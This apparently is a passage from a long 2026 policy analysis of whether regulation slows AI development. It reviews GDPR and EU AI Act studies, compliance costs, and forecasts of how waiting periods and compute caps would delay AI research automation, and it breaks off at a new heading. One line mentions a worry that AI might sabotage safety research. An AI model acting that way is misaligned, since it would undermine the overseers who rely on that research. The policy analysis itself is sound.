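Most of the evidence concerns environmental rules, and it supports the weak version more than the strong one. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation, especially when firms could choose how to comply. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation* describes a test of both versions by Lanoie and others, in which regulated firms spent more on research but their business performance still suffered overall. Across 103 publications on productivity and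 competitiveness, the most likely result was no statistically significant effect.

Even the weak version is hard to apply to AI. A factory owner who faces a limit on emissions looks for cleaner processes, which researchers count as green innovation. The equivalent under the invented Act would be better tests for dangerous abilities, which might be very useful without making any model more capable. A developer that moves 50 researchers from capabilities to safety does as much research as before, but its next model will probably arrive later. But some research serves both purposes. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful.

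### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use the personal data of people in the EU. Violators can be fined up to 4% of annual revenue. Economists have studied it more closely than any AI law, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite the results.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the apps they never released included some that would have.

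This is mainly a before-and-after comparison. The GDPR covers any app that handles EU residents' data, wherever its developer is, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding apps that the law did not affect. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, pointed to another cause: in 2018, Google began removing outdated apps from its store for the first time. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store also had to comply with the GDPR, but it lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, having already shrunk by 8%.

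Apple already charged developers $99 a year and regularly removed old apps, so it may have had fewer marginal apps to lose. Google's purge also can't explain why developers said they had withdrawn or withheld apps themselves. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably did reduce the number of apps, but by less than a third.

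In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in EU technology firms with investment in American ones between January 2014 and April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, EU firms had 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American firms. The drop was about 31% for firms that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. It was larger for companies that sold to consumers than for those that sold to businesses. This pattern strengthens the case that the GDPR was responsible, because a general European downturn would be less likely to produce it.

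The 26.1% could still overstate the EU's loss. Suppose the EU and the US each have 100 deals a month, and a law leads investors to move ten deals from the EU to the US. The EU then has 90 and the US has 110. The gap is 20 deals, twice what the EU lost, and worldwide investment has not changed. Jia, Jin and Wagman got similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the US, so US gains alone can't explain the drop.

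Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that established American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to finance them alone. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors' deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 a month to 50, while their deals at home rose from about 200 to 350.

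The evidence from patents is more mixed. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, found that European patent applications for privacy technology grew 22.6% after the GDPR, while American ones grew 47.4%. When they counted only the patents they treat as higher in quality, those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, European applications grew 71% and American ones 44%. But a team from Paris, Munich and Milan would pass this filter and a team from Boston, Austin and Seattle would not, so the filter may partly measure cooperation between neighbouring countries.

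### French firms that stay small

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, is one of the best-designed studies on the subject, though it examines labour law rather than technology law. French firms face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. For example, they must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. The paper uses this threshold to compare firms that are almost the same size but face very different costs if they grow.

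The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. That alone doesn't prove much, since firms that choose to stay at 49 may be unambitious for other reasons. So Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded to rising demand in their export markets. Most innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

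The French rules reduced only incremental inventions, not radical ones, which Aghion and colleagues identified by how often later patents cited them or how new their wording was. A small improvement might push a firm just over the threshold without earning enough to cover the extra costs, whereas a big one would easily pay for a works council. By contrast, some firms responded to the GDPR by moving from radical new products to incremental ones. The difference may be because the French rules make growth more expensive, while the GDPR makes it riskier to try new uses of data. Neither result reliably predicts how an AI law would affect breakthroughs.

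AI laws have thresholds too. New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and reserves some duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A frontier developer is unlikely to turn down customers to stay under $500 million, which is about what a single frontier training run cost in 2025. The compute threshold is easier to avoid. According to the disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, most of the company's 2026 models fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier.

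### Early results on the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Most research so far covers the effects of the proposal during the period when companies expected new duties but did not yet have them.

A 2025 thesis from Milan used the business database Crunchbase to follow more than 55,000 AI startups founded between 2005 and 2023. It used difference-in-differences to compare the EU with the United States before and after April 2021. The table illustrates the calculation with invented numbers.

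| | New AI startups before | New AI startups after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| US | 2,000 | 2,600 | +30% |

If the EU would have grown as fast as the US without the proposal, it would have had 1,300 new startups. By this method, the proposal prevented 200 of them, or about 15%, even though the EU had more startups than before. The real data also showed a significant decline in the EU relative to the US, and the result held in several alternative versions of the analysis. The same approach applied to the GDPR in the Milan study showed only a slight and temporary effect.

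The result depends on whether the number of startups in Europe would have followed the US trend without the AI Act. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so founders everywhere were rushing to start AI companies during 13 of the 32 full months after the proposal. New startups became about 20% more common in industries highly exposed to generative AI than in other industries. America had the leading developers and far more venture capital, so its founders could probably respond faster. If ChatGPT alone raised the number of startups by 30% in America and 10% in Europe, the table would look the same even though the AI Act had no effect.

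The US is therefore a poor comparison after ChatGPT's release, but a better one before it if the two regions had been moving together. A simple test is to end the data in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, since any decline that had appeared by then can't be due to ChatGPT. Analysts could also subtract the change in startups that don't use AI, which would remove general differences between the two economies, such as how they recovered from the pandemic. If Crunchbase records American startups sooner after their founding than European ones, the last year or two of data will make Europe look worse than it was.

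The proposal's effects look different in medicine. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined six years of data on AI medical device approvals, related patents and venture funding, and found no sustained, statistically significant change after the announcement. The only hint of a difference was in OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries diverged.

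Both results could be right. Makers of medical devices already had to satisfy strict safety regulators, so new rules changed their prospects less than those of someone planning a recruitment app. Devices also take years to develop, and many of those approved after 2021 would have been under way before then, whereas a founder can drop an idea as soon as a bill is published. The lack of a significant change also does not rule out a modest effect, since approvals and patents vary a good deal from year to year.

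Tomić and Dragičević found the most favourable result for the EU. European patent applications in core AI technologies were 97.9% higher in 2021 than the average for 2016 to 2020. American applications rose by 78.6%, and those from the rest of the world by 102.3%, slightly more than Europe's. But 2021 was the year of the proposal, and the research behind most of that year's applications must have started earlier.

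Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a "synthetic" EU, a weighted mix of the US, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland that had followed a similar path before 2021. AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU. When they repeated the calculation for eleven countries outside the EU, the EU's result ranked seventh of the twelve, so a gap like this could easily arise by chance. The EU was also spending heavily on technology, with €43 billion for its Chips Act alone. Public support and regulation grew so closely together that they could not separate the effects of the two.

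These results count against the claim that the AI Act caused an immediate collapse in European AI research, but they don't show that it sped research up. European research and development spending, as a share of GDP, rose by 4.4% around the time the Act was proposed, while America's rose by 10.5%. Tomić and Dragičević attribute the gap to long-standing causes such as fragmented capital markets, because it had been widening since 2005 and did not widen faster after any of the laws they studied. They estimate that the strictness of regulation explains about 2% of the gap, but their index covers product markets in general and can't isolate the effect of AI rules.

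Some comparisons are too simple to support any verdict. Ion (2025), in *AI in Business*, compared France with Britain and concluded that businesses' AI adoption is 35 percentage points lower where an AI law exists. With only one country on each side, anything else that changed in France but not in Britain counts as an effect of the law. Most of the AI Act's duties also did not apply yet.

### Uncertainty may do more harm than rules

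*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, April 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reviews research on the GDPR, medical devices and other fields. It concludes that regulation has mixed effects, but that uncertainty about the rules discourages innovation much more consistently. In one study it cites, companies with the first medical device of its kind spent about a third longer in the US approval process than companies that followed with similar devices. The extra delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance.

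The proposal of the AI Act alone might have discouraged founders, partly because in 2021 they knew that rules were coming but not what the final text would require or how strictly officials would enforce it. The EU's later decision to postpone the duties for high-risk systems gave companies more time, but it also showed that official dates can change.

Removing rules can cause uncertainty too. Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws in court could itself disrupt innovation. The challenges could leave companies unsure for years which laws will survive.

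An analyst still can't treat uncertainty as separate from regulation, because a new law is usually unclear at first and so causes part of the harm from uncertainty. A vague law adds uncertainty if no law was otherwise expected, while a clear one removes the uncertainty that years of argument over competing bills would have caused. Much of the evidence also comes from outside technology, including work on uncertain monetary policy, and it is most relevant to small firms that can't afford to prepare for several outcomes.

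### The case that rules slow progress

People who think regulation slows progress can accept that much of this evidence is weak, because the cost that worries them most is hard to observe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as an opportunity cost. In the short run, the cost of a rule is what companies and officials spend on it and the output they give up. In the long run, it also includes products that are never built, and surveys can't fully capture that loss because they can't include companies that were never founded.

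The app study gives this argument some support. If nobody can tell which attempts will succeed, a rule that reduces the number of attempts will prevent some successes. AI research is also unpredictable, so a developer that runs fewer experiments might miss the most important one. Better models help with later research, so an early loss could grow. Because AI has many uses, a badly designed rule about models could hold back medicine, manufacturing and education at once.

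State laws could make the problem worse. American state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, although fewer than 100 became law. A company that operates nationally has to follow all of these laws, even if each one looks harmless on its own, and large states such as California can in effect set the rules for smaller ones.

*Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by The App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their products, and a third had removed or downgraded features to comply. But 44% of small American companies also reported delays, even though the US has no comparable federal AI law. The difference of about 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60%, though both figures rely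 on reports from companies with an interest in lighter regulation.

The argument from unseen losses is a good reason to count more than the cost of forms and lawyers, but we can't use it to measure those losses. A lack of regulation can also cause unseen losses, such as sales a developer never makes because customers don't trust its product. Cato identifies slower diffusion, meaning slower adoption of AI, as the greatest threat from regulation. Its argument therefore applies more strongly to laws that restrict many small companies' use of AI than to laws that require a few frontier developers to publish safety plans.

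### From startups to frontier developers

Studies of startups and apps count companies, products or deals, but frontier development depends on a few companies with enormous budgets. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. If a law stopped a quarter of the smaller deals and none of the very large ones, the number of deals would fall by almost a quarter, but the money invested would fall by only about 7%, and the frontier developers might lose no funding.

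Large companies also seem to cope better with regulation. Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that companies in 61 countries that were exposed to the GDPR lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies did worse than average, while large IT companies showed no significant decline.

Startups still matter to the frontier in the long run. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and xAI in 2023, so a rule that deterred the founders of the next such company could slow development years later. A rule that weakened new competitors might also give the existing leaders less reason to hurry. The startup studies can't show how often either effect occurs, because almost none of the 55,000 companies in the Milan data will ever train a frontier model.

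Studying the frontier developers themselves would be better, but difference-in-differences would help little. There are only a handful of them, and the RAISE Act applies to any that offer their models in New York, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with. An analyst would have to look at what happened inside each company, such as whether it started training later or moved researchers onto compliance work.

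In the meantime, the known duties give some idea of the burden on developers. Under New York's RAISE Act, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares an earlier version of the Act with SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Both require developers to report safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires official permission to train a model.

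The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, has tried to estimate how much work compliance takes. Its *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked leading language models to read the original RAISE bill and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. This is a weak method, but official figures may be no better. In AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, two of the models estimated that a California risk-assessment rule would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while the official estimate was 120.

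The table compares these costs with a $500 million training run, assuming that an hour of work costs $300.

| Cost | Amount | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| AEI's highest estimate, 2,810 hours | $0.84 million | 0.17% |
| Ten times that estimate | $8.4 million | 1.7% |
| Largest penalty for one violation | $1 million | 0.2% |

The penalty is the maximum allowed under the amended RAISE Act, which New York will enforce from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

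European estimates are also low. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest draft rules for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. But AEI opposes the New York law, and its estimate of that law's cost is also tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage similarly judged that large companies could meet most of the draft EU code's heaviest requirements, though he had other concerns about the draft.

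A fixed compliance cost becomes a smaller share of the cost of a model as models become more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, a duty that costs 1% as much as a training run this year will cost about 0.3% as much as a training run next year.

Staff time may matter more than money, since good researchers are scarce. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, and 2,810 hours of compliance work occupies the equivalent of one and a half of them for a year. The formula Tadepalli uses gives research labour an exponent of 0.55, so the pace of development would fall by about 0.08%, and a capability a year away would arrive about seven hours late. To delay it by a month, the rules would have to occupy about 135 of the 1,000 researchers full-time.

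These estimates leave out the compute that tests use and the time developers spend waiting. A law that required no paperwork but made a developer wait three months before training its next model could slow development far more than one that required reports costing $10 million a year.

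## Calculating how long a policy delays AI

Forecasters estimate how long a policy delays AI by building a mathematical model of AI development and running it twice. For the baseline, they enter the compute, staff and other inputs they expect without the policy. They then change whatever the policy affects, run the model again, and subtract the baseline arrival date from the new one. The delay can be shorter or longer than the wait a policy imposes. A developer made to wait three months might lose very little time if it improves its methods in the meantime, or it might lose time on every later model too.

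Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 7 months in the baseline, and a policy would increase that doubling time to 14 months. A capability four doublings away would arrive in 28 months without the policy and 56 months with it, a delay of 28 months. Showing that the policy would increase the doubling time to 14 months rather than 8 is much harder than calculating the delay.

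### From slower compute growth to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens when compute grows more slowly. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 while developers' compute also grew exponentially. Their model starts with

$$Y = F(AC)$$

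where $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is the compute used for training, and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. If $A$ doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. The function $F$ converts the product, known as effective compute, into a time horizon.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

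The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and $E$ is the compute for experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of $A$, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. More experiments raise it. Past successes lower it, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. While experimental compute grows steadily, these two effects settle into a balance:

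$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of the quantity in the subscript. If experimental compute stopped growing, $A^{\beta}$ would keep rising while $E^{\lambda}$ stayed constant, so algorithmic progress would gradually fade.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training compute and experimental compute both grow as fast as a developer's total research compute, $R$. Combining the equations gives

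$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They use values of about 0.45 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, so everything in front of $g_R$ comes to about 0.9. Its exact size matters less than whether it stays constant. If it does, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

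Past trends suggest that $\gamma$ was constant up to 2025, since both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues also tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. A single value of $\gamma$ explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Because they tested only two families, the researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

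The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute. Under that projection, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

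The slowdown in this forecast comes from a company's budget, but a law that slowed compute growth by the same amount would cause the same delay in the model. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays get longer, and AI that can do one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

All of this assumes that compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research can multiply much faster than human researchers, and a model that includes them could produce a very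 different result.

### How 2026 changed the baseline

METR's latest update puts the best models' time horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is a little over four weeks, so one-month tasks are about two doublings away and would arrive in mid-2027 at the current rate. The compute slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast starts around 2028, too late to delay them. With METR's updated figures, the four-year delay would therefore disappear even if the forecast's equations are entirely right.

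The faster progress also tests the equations. If $\gamma$ and the other constants have not changed, the time horizon can grow twice as fast only if compute also grows twice as fast. If METR is right that AI itself caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, a model that omits AIs doing research now leaves out the main cause. The compute model is more plausible if Tadepalli is right that compute explains much of the speed-up.

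METR's report also changed other people's baselines. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Cotra warned that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policies to slow it, revised its forecasts within days.

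In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that every forecaster in the group now expected AI to fully automate AI research in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development much, so their forecasts are a suitable baseline for judging policies that would slow it.

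### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's second essay, from November 2026, proposed a legal waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent models from building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei doesn't object to AI companies using AI to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years.

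Anthropic is trying a milder version on itself. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's essay, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The table shows the median delay to two milestones. AI research counts as fully automated when AI matches the best human researchers at it.

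| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by much less. The model's median estimate is two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

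The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's wording would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, which would shorten the delay.

The delay also depends on when the law starts the waiting period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that it could start at the first saved version of a model, the final one, or any version similar enough to the one the company ends up using. If an early version counts, much of the wait could pass while the company is still training the model. The post's proposal closes this gap by starting a separate waiting period for each version when the company files a digital fingerprint of it with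 an auditor. The proposal would let the company keep training during the wait, partly because a ban on training would let better methods accumulate unused, which is a form of overhang.

### Why the delay differs from the wait

During a waiting period, a company continues its research with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the wait delays the company by 30 days.

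More generally, if a wait lasts $w$ days, the time lost on each new model is

$$w\left(1-\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

where $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the speeds of research with the old and new models. (This holds as long as each model takes longer to develop than the wait lasts.) If the new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait costs about five days.

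These losses add up, because each late model delays the next one and the company then has to wait again. If every model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait for each model sets research back by 30 days after one new model, 60 days after two and 120 days after four. The total delay is therefore shorter than a single wait at first, but it can grow much longer.

A waiting rule has its largest effect if AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, concludes that people who doubt this will happen can support the rule without giving up much, because they would expect it to cause little delay.

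The pre-training delay slows AI development so little because it happens only once and stops only one activity. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the training run can use better methods when it starts. Much progress doesn't depend on pre-training, as Kaplan's figures for the Claude Sonnet models showed.

The same reasoning explains why a 14-day wait can cause a longer delay than a six-week pause in pre-training. If Anthropic applies the wait to every model, it loses a little time with each one, and Lifland's median estimate is a delay of two to four weeks. The pause causes a delay of two or three days because it applies to a single run.

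### Which milestone the delay refers to

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates that a 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by 126 days and a 14-day period would delay it by 37 days.

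The same wait therefore delays the automation of AI research by about two months, but superintelligence by about four. A supporter and an opponent of the rule could quote different figures without disagreeing about its effects. A labour minister would probably care most about when AI automates white-collar work. For someone who worries that AI will sabotage safety research, the relevant date is when AI takes over that research.

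The delay also isn't proportional to the wait. A 60-day wait is more than four times as long as a 14-day one but causes only 3.4 times the delay. An analyst estimating the effect of a six-month wait has to run the model again rather than triple the 60-day result.

Whether four months is a lot depends on the purpose. Gould and Bostock point out that it is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risks. Lifland welcomes the rule but wants a longer gap, and the AI Futures Project had earlier suggested nine months.

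But four months is substantial compared with the time left in the baseline. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) reports that the group's median forecast for the automation of nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. A rule that started in January and delayed this by 3.5 to 5 months would lengthen the remaining six months or so by more than half.

A waiting period before companies can use a new model for research does not necessarily delay the model's release. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would often sell a new model to the public before they could use it to develop the next one. An analyst who looked only at release dates would then miss the delay in research, at least at first.

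### Capping compute

A government could instead limit how much compute goes into improving AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check these disclosures. Companies would then move most of their compute from capability research to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

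The formula Tadepalli uses gives a rough check on that figure. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, so a 15% cap would leave about a quarter of that. The formula raises compute to the power of 0.45, and $0.25^{0.45}$ is about 0.54, so research would continue at 54% of its former pace if the cap affected only experiments. A capability that was six months away would take 11 months, arriving five months later.

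But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If they do nearly all the work and their number also falls to a quarter, research slows to a quarter of its pace. The same capability would take 24 months instead of 6, a delay of 18 months. Larsen and Dean's figure of one year is plausible because it lies between these two results, but the delay depends heavily on how much of the research AI already does.

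In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) explain that a compute cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has more effect later, when new models contribute more to research. They think combining the two would be best, and that a cap alone is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better.

The best evidence against relying on caps comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments behind each improvement took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the improvements researchers could still have developed under various caps.

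Even capping compute at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have allowed about half of the algorithmic improvements. So would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that frontier developers use by the tens of thousands. The transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight much older chips. A quarter of the improvements took hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

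That seems to contradict Whitfill and colleagues, whose equations imply that algorithmic progress would fade if experimental compute stopped growing. Part of the explanation is that Barnett studied past improvements. Excluding improvements that needed hardly any compute, the number of operations behind a typical one has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take about $10^{24}$ operations and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress, even though it would be far below what frontier developers used for training in 2025.

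The count also leaves out much of the compute used. Papers leave out the ideas that failed, and often it is other researchers who later show that a method works at full scale. Barnett's list also excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so a strict cap might block fewer ideas than the count suggests.

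A further problem for the argument against caps is that a method may help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers under a tight cap could invent this method and drop it because it hardly seemed to help. Even if they kept it, they would get only the small benefit unless the cap let them train a large model. Barnett's result therefore shows that many ideas would survive a cap, but not that AI would keep improving at nearly the same speed.

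### How far to trust the numbers

A figure such as 126 days is much less precise than it looks. Lifland describes the AI Futures Project's estimates as medians of wide distributions. Whitfill and colleagues' framework implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

An estimated delay can still be more reliable than the dates used to calculate it. If a forecast puts a capability a year too early both with and without the policy, the error cancels out when the analyst subtracts one date from the other. An error about how much AI speeds up research does not cancel out, because it also changes the estimate of how much time a company loses to a waiting period. A 60-day wait sets a company back 30 days per AI model if each new model doubles the speed of research, but only ten days if each makes research 20% faster.

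ronbodkin shows how much can depend on one such assumption. The post adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. One is the ability to tell which small experiments will also work at large scale, which AI can learn from clear feedback. The other is the ability to tell whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to measure. If AI gets better at both equally fast, it can automate nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it learns the second much more slowly, the date moves to February 2029. The 20 months between these dates are at least four times the delay Lifland expects from the waiting period. If the slower version is right, the waiting period would probably cause a shorter delay, since each new model would help less with research.

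Nobody has yet compared the models' estimates with the results of a real policy, because no government has imposed a waiting period on AI research and Anthropic's 14-day experiment has only just begun. The forecasters' record on the baseline is another reason for doubt. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, the group shortened its forecasts considerably because of one report from METR. The change was reasonable, but it suggests that the group's earlier distributions were too narrow or that it now gives a single report too much weight.

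In the same August post, they described problems with using METR's time horizon to predict when AI will fully automate coding. Nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They have since added other methods, and they prefer one that estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolates from that.

Several of these estimates also come from the AI Futures Project or build on its work. Gould and Bostock used the group's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Larsen and Dean belong to the group, and ronbodkin started from its work. The group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to present milder measures as too weak. Whitfill and colleagues built a separate model, but they too relied on METR's measurements, and Becker works at METR.

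The two models disagree about how much a waiting period would delay AI. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI cannot speed up research unless developers get more compute, so a waiting period would have no effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress accelerates mainly because AI helps with research, so a waiting period would have a large effect. In both models, slower compute growth delays AI. An analyst can therefore be more confident that restricting compute would slow development than that a waiting period would, but the size of either effect is uncertain.

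Forecasts by outside experts could help because they need not share one model's assumptions. An organiser could ask, "When will AI fully automate AI research if Congress passes a 60-day waiting period in 2027?" and then ask for the date if Congress does not. The difference between the two dates can be a badly misleading estimate of the delay, because Congress is more likely to pass such a law if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. The law's passage would therefore be a sign that full automation is close.

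Suppose an expert thinks AI research is equally likely to be on course for full automation in 2028 or in 2032. The expert gives a law an 80% chance of passing in the fast case and 20% in the slow one, and believes it would cause a three-month delay in either. The expert's average date for full automation would then be early 2029 if the law passes and early 2031 if it doesn't. The expert believes the law slows AI down by three months, but comparing these averages makes it look as if the law speeds AI up by about two years, because the law is more likely to pass in the fast case.

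A better question would hold everything else fixed by asking experts to imagine that the law passes or fails by a single vote, with AI progress up to that day the same in both cases. The organiser could also ask separately how much faster each new model makes research and how many models the rule would cover, because the answers would show why the experts disagree.

Nobody will ever observe both dates, so these forecasts can't be scored directly. But the same experts could predict things that become known within months, such as what share of Anthropic's research is done by AI by the summer or how long the company's next model takes to develop. Experts who predict these well would deserve more weight when they estimate the delay.

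## Catch-up, relocation and rivals' responses

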